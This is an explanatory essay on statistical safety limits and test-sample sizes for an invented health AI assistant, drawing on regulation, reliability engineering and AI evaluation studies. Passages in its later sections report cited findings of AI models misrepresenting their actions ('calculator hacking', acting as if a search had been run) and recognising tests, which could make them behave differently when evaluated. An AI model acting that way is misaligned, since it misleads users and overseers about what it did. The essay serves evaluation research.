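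In *acceptance sampling*, a buyer of manufactured goods inspects a sample from each delivery to decide whether to accept all of it. Because one product can have several kinds of defect, the buyer classes defects as critical, major or minor and sets a separate limit for each class, often allowing no critical defects in the sample. A delivery of kettles might pass with a few scratched lids but fail because of one exposed wire.

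The same separation helps within a subdomain. Suppose one answer about chest pain never mentions an ambulance and another mentions it in a clumsy sentence. Both fall short, but only the first has anything like a 1 in 50 chance of leading to death or lasting injury. If graders count both as failures, the assistant may miss its 0.1% limit because of style, and the team may respond by relaxing the limit. A better approach is to keep 0.1% for dangerous failures and give minor faults their own, looser limit. Evaluators should also be careful with a rule of no critical defects, because finding none in a sample of 80 is still compatible with a rate of 3.7%.

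British nuclear regulation uses two risk thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable. Under a common principle in safety regulation, operators must reduce risks between two such thresholds as far as is reasonably practicable, which prevents them from treating the upper limit as a target. If the assistant fails in 0.4% of medication conversations, it meets its limit of 0.5%, but the company should still correct an error about insulin that would take an afternoon to fix.

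### The emergency injector

The closest medical precedent is the injector that people carry for severe allergic reactions. The user may get only one chance, and nobody can check beforehand that a single-use injector works. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) recommends demonstrating with 95% confidence that the injector is 99.999% reliable, meaning it fails to inject at most once in 100,000 attempts.

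FDA chose a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for injectors partly because recent applications had shown that makers could achieve it. In FDA's experience, a rate of around 1 in 10,000 probably leads to unacceptable numbers of injuries and to recalls. Requiring a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 could cause shortages or delay new products, given current technology. Considering feasibility is reasonable because a patient with no injector is worse off than one whose injector has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing.

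The guidance has been a draft since April 2020 and isn't binding, but ONdrugDelivery's *Understanding Your Process Reliability* reports that the agency has asked some makers to meet the target for injectors already on the market as well as for new ones. Slides by the manufacturer Kindeva (2025) still cite the guidance.

To show this reliability by firing finished injectors, a maker would need about 300,000 of them to work without a single failure. The draft guidance describes a cheaper approach:

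1. Put "failure to inject" at the top of a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes.
2. Continue until each branch ends in a basic event, such as a needle that doesn't extend far enough.
3. Measure the relevant parts and estimate the probability of each basic event from the measurements.
4. Check whether one cause could trigger several events at once, and combine the probabilities.
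5. Use the results to work out how many finished injectors to test.

Measuring parts takes far fewer tests than recording only whether they pass or fail, because a measurement shows how close each part came to failing. Suppose a needle must extend at least 15 mm, and a few dozen needles average 17 mm with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The limit is ten standard deviations below the average, so a short needle is extremely unlikely. Pass or fail results for the same needles would show only that none was too short. The calculation assumes that the lengths follow a known distribution even far from the average, which might not be true of a batch from a badly adjusted machine.

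Most of this doesn't carry over to a language model. No physical measurement shows how close an answer about chest pain came to leaving out the ambulance, and nobody can separately test the part of a neural network that handles insulin, as the discussion of IEC 62304 explained. A fault tree can still help with the safeguards around the model. Suppose the model fails in 1% of urgent conversations, and a separate filter, tested on its own, misses 10% of dangerous answers. If the filter's misses are independent of what made the model fail, dangerous answers reach users in 0.1% of urgent conversations, which just meets the limit. If the filter instead misses half of the model's failures because the same slang confuses both systems, the rate is 0.5%. The evaluator therefore has to test the filter on the model's real failures, rather than multiply two rates measured separately.

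### Comparing the assistant with people

A company might propose a simpler standard: the assistant should fail no more often than a person doing the same job. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Comparing the assistant with people also prevents the mistake of rejecting one that is safer than the people it would replace. Suppose nurses on a telephone line fail in 1% of urgent conversations, and an assistant fails in 0.5%. If the assistant replaced the nurses for all 25,000 conversations, serious harms would fall from 5 a month to 2.5, yet the 0.1% limit would keep it off the market.

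That argument depends on what users would otherwise do. Some would have called the nurses, but others would have searched the web, asked a relative or gone straight to hospital. If the assistant draws people away from the emergency department, nurses are the wrong comparison. A comparison with nurses also requires that they and the assistant handle the same cases, and that the same graders judge both by one written standard. A failure rate for nurses from a published study of other patients is weak evidence.

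Even when the average is fair, an assistant could do better than the nurses overall and still do worse on asthma. Different nurses make different mistakes, and one may catch another's, but a single model can repeat the same mistake with every user who describes asthma in a certain way.

Baselines can also move. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers compare their systems with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, similar to the gradual decline that can follow when a company compares each update only with the last. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both let the company consider competitors' practices when judging whether its own safeguards are adequate. If every company does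 this, one company's lower standard can give the others a reason to lower theirs.

The health assistant should still have to meet a fixed limit on its failure rate to pass, with human performance used to check whether that limit is sensible. If careful nurses can't get below 1% on the same cases, a limit of 0.1% may be stricter than anyone can justify, or graders following the written standard may be marking safe answers as failures. If nurses fail only once in 5,000 conversations, the 0.1% limit is too loose for a service that replaces them.

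### A limit on excess caution

Like the written standard, the 0.1% limit needs a separate limit on excess caution, or an assistant could meet it by sending everyone to the emergency department. The 1 in 50 chance of harm doesn't apply to an unnecessary hospital visit, and combining both errors in one failure rate would hide which one had changed.

Suppose that 20,000 of the 25,000 conversations about urgent symptoms each month don't call for emergency care. If the company allows the assistant to send 10% of these users to hospital anyway, the result could be up to 2,000 unnecessary visits a month. Those visits would be only 0.2% of all one million conversations, so using that total as the denominator would make the problem look small.

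The 10% is invented. The right figure depends on local hospitals, what a visit costs the user, and how much the user trusts the warnings. A user who has gone to hospital three times for nothing may ignore the fourth warning, and the evaluator would still grade that warning as a pass. Too much caution can therefore cause more serious harm without raising the measured failure rate.

Refusals need the same treatment, but some are dangerous as well as unhelpful. If the assistant won't say whether to take ibuprofen with food, the user loses a little time, and the refusal belongs under the limit on caution. But refusing to tell someone who has taken a double dose of a heart drug to get help leaves out something essential, so it counts as an ordinary failure toward the 0.5%. The Chinese standard's 5% limit on refusing questions that a model should answer is a possible starting point for harmless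 refusals.

Developers can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but the models tested on *AcuityBench* erred in both directions. The assistant has to meet both limits with the same settings. If no level of caution achieves that, the assistant has to get better at telling emergencies apart from minor complaints.

### Whether AI failures have a probability at all

Khlaaf objects that failure rates come from hardware engineering and don't suit AI. Hardware parts fail at random, for example when radiation disrupts a component, and engineers have measured how often this happens. Software failures are systematic. If two parts of a program wrongly change the same variable at once, the fault lies in the design and remains until someone fixes it. Measuring such failures as though they were random reveals little about their cause, so developers of conventional safety software use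 more rigorous methods to meet higher integrity levels instead of measuring a failure rate.

Khlaaf argues that AI makes this harder. Many of the methods that build confidence in ordinary software don't work on machine-learning models, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Models also fail in new ways that nobody can quantify in advance. Khlaaf adds that no one can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use, and proposes describing the specific conditions in which it should work, as makers of self-driving cars do.

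Khlaaf is right that a failure rate doesn't explain a failure, but the rate can still be meaningful. Even if a model always gives the same wrong answer to the same question, users ask different questions, and some share of them will run into the fault. An evaluator can estimate that share by sampling conversations. The estimate holds only for one version of the model and one mix of users, so it could suddenly become wrong if a risky diet spread on social media. Defining the conditions of use, as Khlaaf proposes, helps because a rate for adults describing new symptoms at home is more informative than a rate for "health". Khlaaf's own example of a risk assessment includes a numerical likelihood, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, for harmful bias in a language model's output.

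In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to set a tolerance for harms that are hard to measure. A developer can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability, for instance by accepting no more than a 10% chance per year that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They also argue that a developer's choice of safeguards implies a level of accepted risk even if the developer never states one, though outsiders can't see what that level is.

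This reply shows that developers can't avoid the judgment, but not that their estimates will be good. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, favor numerical estimates with safety margins, but concede that the result may be a very broad range for rare or novel catastrophes. Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where the data support them and carefully described scenarios where the error bars are too wide. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability rules because nobody can work out the odds across so many kinds of emergency. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

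Failure rates are easier to measure for the health assistant than for a catastrophe, because failures at rates between 0.1% and 5% are common enough to observe and a million conversations a month provide plenty of data. The chance that a failure causes harm is less certain. The earlier section on rating harm put it between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300 for medication, which gives an acceptable failure rate between 1.5% and 0.15%. For suicide and self-harm, a range of 1 in 200 to 1 in 10 gives limits from 0.4% to 0.02%. A company that wants a safety margin can choose a limit toward the strict end and relax it if better evidence on harm arrives. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against a company that reports "0.5%" as if the chance of harm were as well established as the failure rate.

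### What AI developers have stated

Few AI developers have published anything as specific as the example's two caps. Many companies have safety frameworks, which are policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

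No framework paired a level of severity with an acceptable probability. OpenAI set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't state what chance of this it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, also without a probability. None of the frameworks set a measurable limit for safeguards on a released model, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed, or documented a process for setting a tolerance.

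Most developers use capability thresholds instead, according to Ziosi and colleagues. These thresholds, like the tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, are based on what a model can do, and reaching one triggers safeguards. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating a probability of harm, but it doesn't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

The low scores measure only what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and companies revise these documents. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and both papers come largely from the same organization, SaferAI. A company that rejects that framework would score badly however careful it was. The policies also cover rare catastrophes, where numbers are hardest to justify. A consumer health assistant fails often enough for its failures to be counted, so its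 developer doesn't have that excuse.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aviation, and that until they do, developers should publish their own and consult the public. The health assistant's company could publish its caps of one serious harm per 50,000 conversations and 0.6 a month in each subdomain. Patients and emergency doctors might well find these caps too high, but they could then dispute specific figures.

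## How many tests each tier needs

Suppose the invented assistant passes all 100 tests on urgent symptoms. An assistant that fails 2% of the time would also pass all 100 about one time in eight, so this result is far too weak to show that the assistant meets its limit of 0.1%. The evaluator has to calculate the number of tests from the limit.

### When every test passes

If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator chooses n so that an assistant exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

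n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The same formula also gives the upper bound after n clean tests, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

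| Subdomain | Acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed | Tests if shared by traffic | Upper bound if those all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and billing | 5% | 59 | 4,023 | 0.07% |
| General wellness | 5% | 59 | 1,676 | 0.18% |
| Medication questions | 0.5% | 598 | 805 | 0.37% |
| Urgent symptoms | 0.1% | 2,995 | 168 | 1.8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.1% | 2,995 | 34 | 8.4% |
| Total | | 6,706 | 6,706 | |

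The last two columns show the result of dividing the same 6,706 tests in proportion to traffic. Suicide and self-harm gets 34 tests, and even if the assistant passes all of them, its failure rate could be as high as 8.4%, which is 84 times the limit. Billing gets 4,023 tests, enough to show a failure rate far lower than the company needs.

The 95% means that an assistant right at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that an assistant that passes meets its limit. If a company tests many bad versions and few good ones, much more than 5% of those that pass could be bad.

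### Allowing one failure

Requiring no failures would often reject assistants that meet the limit. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. Even one with a rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would be rejected about one time in four.

The evaluator can allow one failure by running more tests. The chance of seeing at most one failure is

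(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1),

and at a limit of 0.1% this falls to 5% at about 4,740 tests, 58% more than before. The assistant with a true rate of 0.01% would then pass 92% of the time instead of 74%. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300 tests.

The evaluator has to choose between these rules before seeing any results. Suppose someone plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,740 to try to pass under the other rule. This raises the chance that an assistant exactly at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%. If the evaluator would extend the run again to 6,300 tests after a second failure, the chance rises to 9.4%. Repairing the one bad answer and counting the other 2,994 as clean is no better, because those tests were run on the version before the repair.

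One way to prevent this is to register the rules where others can see them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before looking at how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real use. They later found two errors in their inputs. After correcting the errors, they still had a favorable result in one comparison, but warned readers not to treat it as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

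### Ten versions of the same question

The formula assumes that tests are independent. But evaluators often write one scenario and then vary the patient's age, the wording or the order of the symptoms, and an assistant that mishandles one version will probably mishandle others. *Intraclass correlation* measures how similar the results are within a scenario. It is 0 if versions of the same scenario have results no more alike than those of different scenarios, and 1 if they always pass or fail together.

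*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, which goes back to Kish (1965). The evaluator divides the number of tests by the *design effect*,

1 + correlation × (tests per scenario − 1).

With ten versions of each of 300 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 811 independent ones. If all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.37%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give. Adding more versions hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be only as informative as 1,000 independent tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that at a correlation of 1, each group of versions counts as a single observation.

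A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With about 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses gave only as much statistical information as 407 independent ones.

The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. The estimate has to come from an earlier version of the system that failed more often, or from a harder test. It is safer to write 2,995 different scenarios for each top-tier subdomain and use extra versions of a scenario to find failures, without counting them toward the total.

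### Graders that miss failures or invent them

If the grader misses 20% of failures, an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time will appear to fail only 0.08% of the time. The formula requires 3,744 clean tests instead of 2,995. If the evaluator also uses ten versions of each scenario, the corrections multiply and the total rises to almost 14,000.

Researchers can measure how much a grader misses by planting failures and counting how many it finds. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the planted faults, and a program that checked fixed rules caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, and at that rate about 3,090 clean tests would be enough.

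The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the faults overall, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. Extra tests can't make up for a grader that never detects one kind of failure. Evaluators should plant several kinds of failure, including omissions, and enough of each, since a grader that catches 45 out of 50 planted failures could still have a true detection rate of only 80%.

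Having the same AI grader grade an answer again adds little information, because a grader that misgrades an answer once usually does so again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models grade each item in a benchmark ten times and found that the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Graders also mistake some good answers for failures. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a grader will flag about 30 of 2,995 good answers, and if the evaluator counts those as failures, even a perfect assistant will almost certainly fail the gate. The evaluator should instead send the flagged answers to experts, who can overturn the grader's decisions. Reading 30 answers takes much less work than reading 2,995, but it won't catch failures that the grader missed.

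*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to correct for both errors without reviewing each flagged answer. The evaluator measures the grader's error rates on a small set of answers that people have labeled, then replaces the limit with

false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × limit.

If the grader has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, a wellness limit of 5% becomes 4.95% after correction. A perfect assistant would score 1%, so it is easy to distinguish from one at the limit. A limit of 0.1% becomes 1.079%, and distinguishing that from 1% would take more than 40,000 tests, even if the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly. The correction is therefore useful in the low tiers, but the top tier needs expert review.

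### Which conversations the result covers

Passing all 2,995 tests supports a 0.1% bound on the failure rate only for conversations like those in the tests. If every test comes from a calm adult writing complete sentences, the results provide little evidence of how the system would respond to a frightened parent who types half a sentence.

To get closer to real use, Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior in three model releases, the rates predicted from these replies and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

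Williams and colleagues underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product. Running more tests in the same setup would have made the forecast more precise without correcting this error.

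Models can also recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. None of the tests was about health, and recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. But if the health assistant is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low, and running more tests won't correct that.

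### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) mainly argues that safety tests need to be both large and realistic. The paper criticizes many published tests for using at most a few hundred prompts, which have no known relationship to what users write. Most studies also repeat these tests too few times to detect rare failures. Such tests are *underpowered*, meaning they have little chance of finding a problem that exists. When millions of people use a chatbot, a failure rate too low for a small test to detect could still affect thousands of them.

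The study examined Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI makes for mental-health support. Four of the study's six authors work for the company. The researchers first ran Ash and several OpenAI models through four published sets of tests, usually repeating each prompt 100 times. On ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, 0.4% of Ash's responses and 29% of GPT-5.2's were harmful. When a follow-up message claimed that the material was for a presentation, Ash's figure rose to 10% and GPT-5.2's fell to 23%.

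These percentages come from 1,000 responses per model, but only ten prompts. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 responses would be worth about 33 independent tests. The clustering can be strong. In another of the test sets, GPT-5.1 directly answered the six riskiest questions about suicide in about 82 of 600 attempts, and 81 of those answers were to a single question. Repeating a question gives a good estimate of how a model handles it, but adds almost no information about how the model handles other questions.

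The researchers then audited 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash has a separate classifier that shows crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. An AI judge read every conversation four times, and clinical psychologists reviewed the ones the judge flagged but the classifier had missed.

| | September | December |
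|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs in which the judge had to flag a conversation | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from Ash either | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.015% across all conversations, or 0.38% across the 800 that the judge flagged. They describe the three as edge cases. In one, the user's only reference to self-harm was the abbreviation "SH".

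For a release decision, the relevant denominator is the number of conversations that involved risk. That was at most about 536 (the 456 that both the judge and the classifier flagged, plus the 80 that psychologists confirmed). Three failures in 536 is a rate of 0.56%, with an upper bound of about 1.4%. The finding of no missed suicide risk ("0 of 20,000") is also weaker than it looks. Even if all 536 conversations had been about suicide, the upper bound would be about 0.6%, six times the limit for the invented assistant.

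The true rate could also be higher because nobody reviewed the conversations that the judge didn't flag, and Stamatis and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. The December result is particularly hard to interpret because the stricter flagging rule sent far fewer conversations to psychologists. The audit still provides much better evidence about ordinary use than ten prompts do. At the rate it found, an evaluator would have to collect about 112,000 random conversations to find 2,995 that involve risk.

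### The limit of what testing can show

At a limit of 0.1%, testing is expensive but possible. Some industries need software that fails far less often. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 1 in a billion. A single copy that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

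Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied the idea to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected the common alternative of running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote, because the reliability calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. Demonstrating this at such low failure rates would also take too many tests.

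They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. A system that gets one input a day could meet the same standard after about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A health assistant is a little like this because an evaluator can run thousands of conversations in parallel, but someone still has to grade them. A limit of 1 in a billion would need about 3 billion conversations, as many as the invented assistant handles in 250 years.

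Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reaches a comparable result for AI. If the feared rate of a harm is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 independent tests with no failures can't provide two-to-one evidence that the true rate is half that. Evaluators need other evidence or further assumptions for failures that rare.

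### Using earlier results

Evaluators might assume that a new version behaves much like the last one. If they count past results for urgent symptoms as 1,000 clean tests of the new version, they would need 1,995 new tests instead of 2,995. This figure comes from a simple Bayesian calculation, which combines earlier evidence with new results.

In the data from Williams and colleagues, the rate of disallowed content about self-harm drifted from 5.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies over three successive updates. The rate for extremism rose about 18-fold in a single update, from 0.1 to 2.0, although these figures are based on very few cases. Relying on earlier results would have been reasonable for self-harm but badly misleading for extremism, and nobody could have known this without testing the new version. It is therefore safer to use earlier results to justify more testing when something looks worse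 than to use them to justify less testing.

### Choosing hard cases and reweighting them

Another approach, called *importance sampling*, is to over-represent the conversations most likely to fail, then correct for this when estimating the failure rate. Suppose 2% of users with urgent symptoms mix two languages, and the evaluator uses 500 of 1,000 tests on them. These users are then 25 times as common in the tests as in real life, so each failure among them counts as 1/25 of a failure. If 10 of the 500 tests fail, they add 0.04 percentage points to the estimated failure rate for the whole subdomain.

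This gives a good estimate where the evaluator expected failures. Even if the other 500 tests all pass, the failure rate among everyone else could still be almost 0.6%. The method saves tests only if the evaluator is right about where failures occur and how common those conversations are.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, measured how often models failed on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. By learning which values caused failures, the researchers matched the precision of random sampling with up to 156 times fewer model runs. However, they knew exactly how often each combination of names and numbers should occur, and nobody has a similar list of all the ways people describe chest pain. They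 also left out pairs of models and problems with too few failures to study.

The same idea can apply to a model's answers instead of the questions it is asked. A model may give different answers to the same question, and harmful ones may be rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer based on how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

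Angell and colleagues also found that a small change in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% after another AI rephrased the request without trying to trick the model. Even a very precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another.

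*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event from a model's answers alone. The method breaks the event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive text. But the method requires a score that rises gradually as answers get worse, and the score may not rise gradually toward an answer that omits the ambulance. The prompts also come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, so Eshra and colleagues caution against reading the results as rates in real use.

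### Extrapolating from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst question will be among many more questions than anyone has tested. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of questions, such as 1,000, and estimate for each the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
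3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as the worst 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a failure once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. If p is the worst question's failure rate, −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 100,000 will produce a failure about once in 50 attempts. A small test might never show a failure, even though the assistant would regularly fail some users.

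When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Their method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the tested ones. It also fits a line to only ten extreme results, so a different sample could change the forecast.

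Later work has tried to improve both the inputs to these forecasts and the models being tested. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this took little computation. Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability of any answer that a judge considers harmful, and they used those estimates to predict risks on new questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that a small set of tasks forecasts their worst behavior more accurately.

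These forecasts are too imprecise to justify approving the assistant for its top tier. When Jones and colleagues predicted the chance that a behavior would appear at least once in a large deployment, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 20. An error that large could make a failure rate of 2% look like 0.1%. An evaluator can still use the method to find the questions about chest pain or overdoses that the assistant comes closest to failing, and write more tests like them.

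## Dividing a fixed budget among the tiers

Clearing all five subdomains takes at least 6,706 tests, and that number is enough only if the assistant passes every one. Suppose the company can pay for only 4,000. If it cuts every subdomain's tests in the same proportion, each top-tier subdomain gets about 1,786. Even if the assistant passes all of these, the upper bound on its failure rate will be 0.17%, well above the 0.1% limit. The other three subdomains fall short in the same way, so the company will have spent its whole budget without clearing any subdomain.

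The company would do better to release the assistant for fewer subdomains. Billing, wellness and medication together need 716 tests, and urgent symptoms need another 2,995. The company could then hand conversations about suicide and self-harm to a human crisis service, and use the last 289 tests to check that the assistant hands them over reliably. This plan is still incomplete, because 289 tests without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of missed handovers.

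### Allocating tests to estimate total harm

An evaluator who wants to estimate the assistant's total harm, rather than clear gates, should divide the tests differently. Let W be conversations × harm chance, which is the number of serious harms a month if every conversation in a subdomain failed. With a failure rate of p and n independent tests, each subdomain adds

W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

to the variance of the estimated total. One more test lowers this by about W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n², and dividing by the cost of a test, c, gives the improvement per dollar. If a dollar buys more improvement in one subdomain than in another, the evaluator should move money there. The best plan is therefore the one where a dollar buys the same improvement everywhere, which happens when n is proportional to

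conversations × harm chance × √(p(1 − p) ÷ c).

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who described the basic rule for surveys in 1934. Weighting it by harm also has a precedent in Gutjahr (1995), *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, which derives the mix of test inputs that gives the most precise estimate of the expected cost of a program's failures in normal use.

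For comparison with the earlier plans, suppose the company can afford the full 6,706 tests after all and every test costs the same. The evaluator expects failure rates of 2% in wellness, 0.5% in medication and 0.1% in the top tier.

| Subdomain | W | Tests | Upper bound if all pass | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and billing | about 0 | 0 | none | 5% |
| General wellness | 2.5 | 84 | 3.5% | 5% |
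| Medication questions | 120 | 2,044 | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Urgent symptoms | 500 | 3,815 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 100 | 763 | 0.39% | 0.1% |

Suicide and self-harm gets a fifth as many tests as urgent symptoms because it has a fifth as much traffic. Even if all 763 of its tests pass, its failure rate could still be almost four times the limit. The best plan for estimating total harm therefore can't show that suicide and self-harm is within its limit. It can't show this for billing either, because billing gets no tests.

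The reverse problem is milder, because a company that tests to clear its gates also gets a reasonable estimate of total harm. At the expected failure rates, the assistant would cause about 1.25 serious harms a month. The standard error of that estimate, roughly its typical error, would be 0.34 under Neyman allocation and 0.46 with the test counts that clear the gates. Dividing the tests in proportion to traffic would raise it to 1.37, which is more than the total itself. All three standard errors treat the harm chance as known. For suicide and self-harm, though, the experts' range ran from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10, and testing the assistant more would not narrow it.

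Cost affects the split less than one might expect because the number of tests a subdomain gets is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per test. Suppose an emergency doctor has to grade the tests on urgent symptoms, which makes each one nine times as expensive as the others. Urgent symptoms then gets a third as many tests relative to the other subdomains, so it has 0.62 tests for every medication test instead of 1.87. On the same total budget, that means about 595 tests on urgent symptoms and 956 on medication, although urgent symptoms still takes 80% of the money. The gate still requires 2,995 clean tests regardless of their cost, and 595 would bound the failure rate only at 0.5%.

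### Minimum shares and unforeseen uses

The simplest way to serve both aims is to reserve enough of the budget for the gates first, then divide the rest by Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) similarly recommends minimum quotas, because a method that optimizes one average can leave very few tests for small groups that matter for safety or fairness.

Minimums also protect against mistakes in the formula's inputs. If someone wrongly sets the harm chance for billing to zero and there is no minimum, billing gets no tests and nobody discovers the mistake. The formula also gives no tests to unforeseen uses, because they have no recorded traffic, so the company has to reserve some tests for them by hand. If 1% of such conversations fail, testing 300 varied ones would give the company a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

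With a budget of 8,000 tests, the company could use 6,706 for the gates and 300 for unforeseen uses. Nearly all of the other 994 should go to medication, where they would improve the estimate of total harm most, cutting its standard error from 0.46 to about 0.37. They would also allow more failures at the medication gate. With about 1,590 medication tests, the assistant could fail three and still meet the 0.5% limit, provided the company chose that rule in advance.

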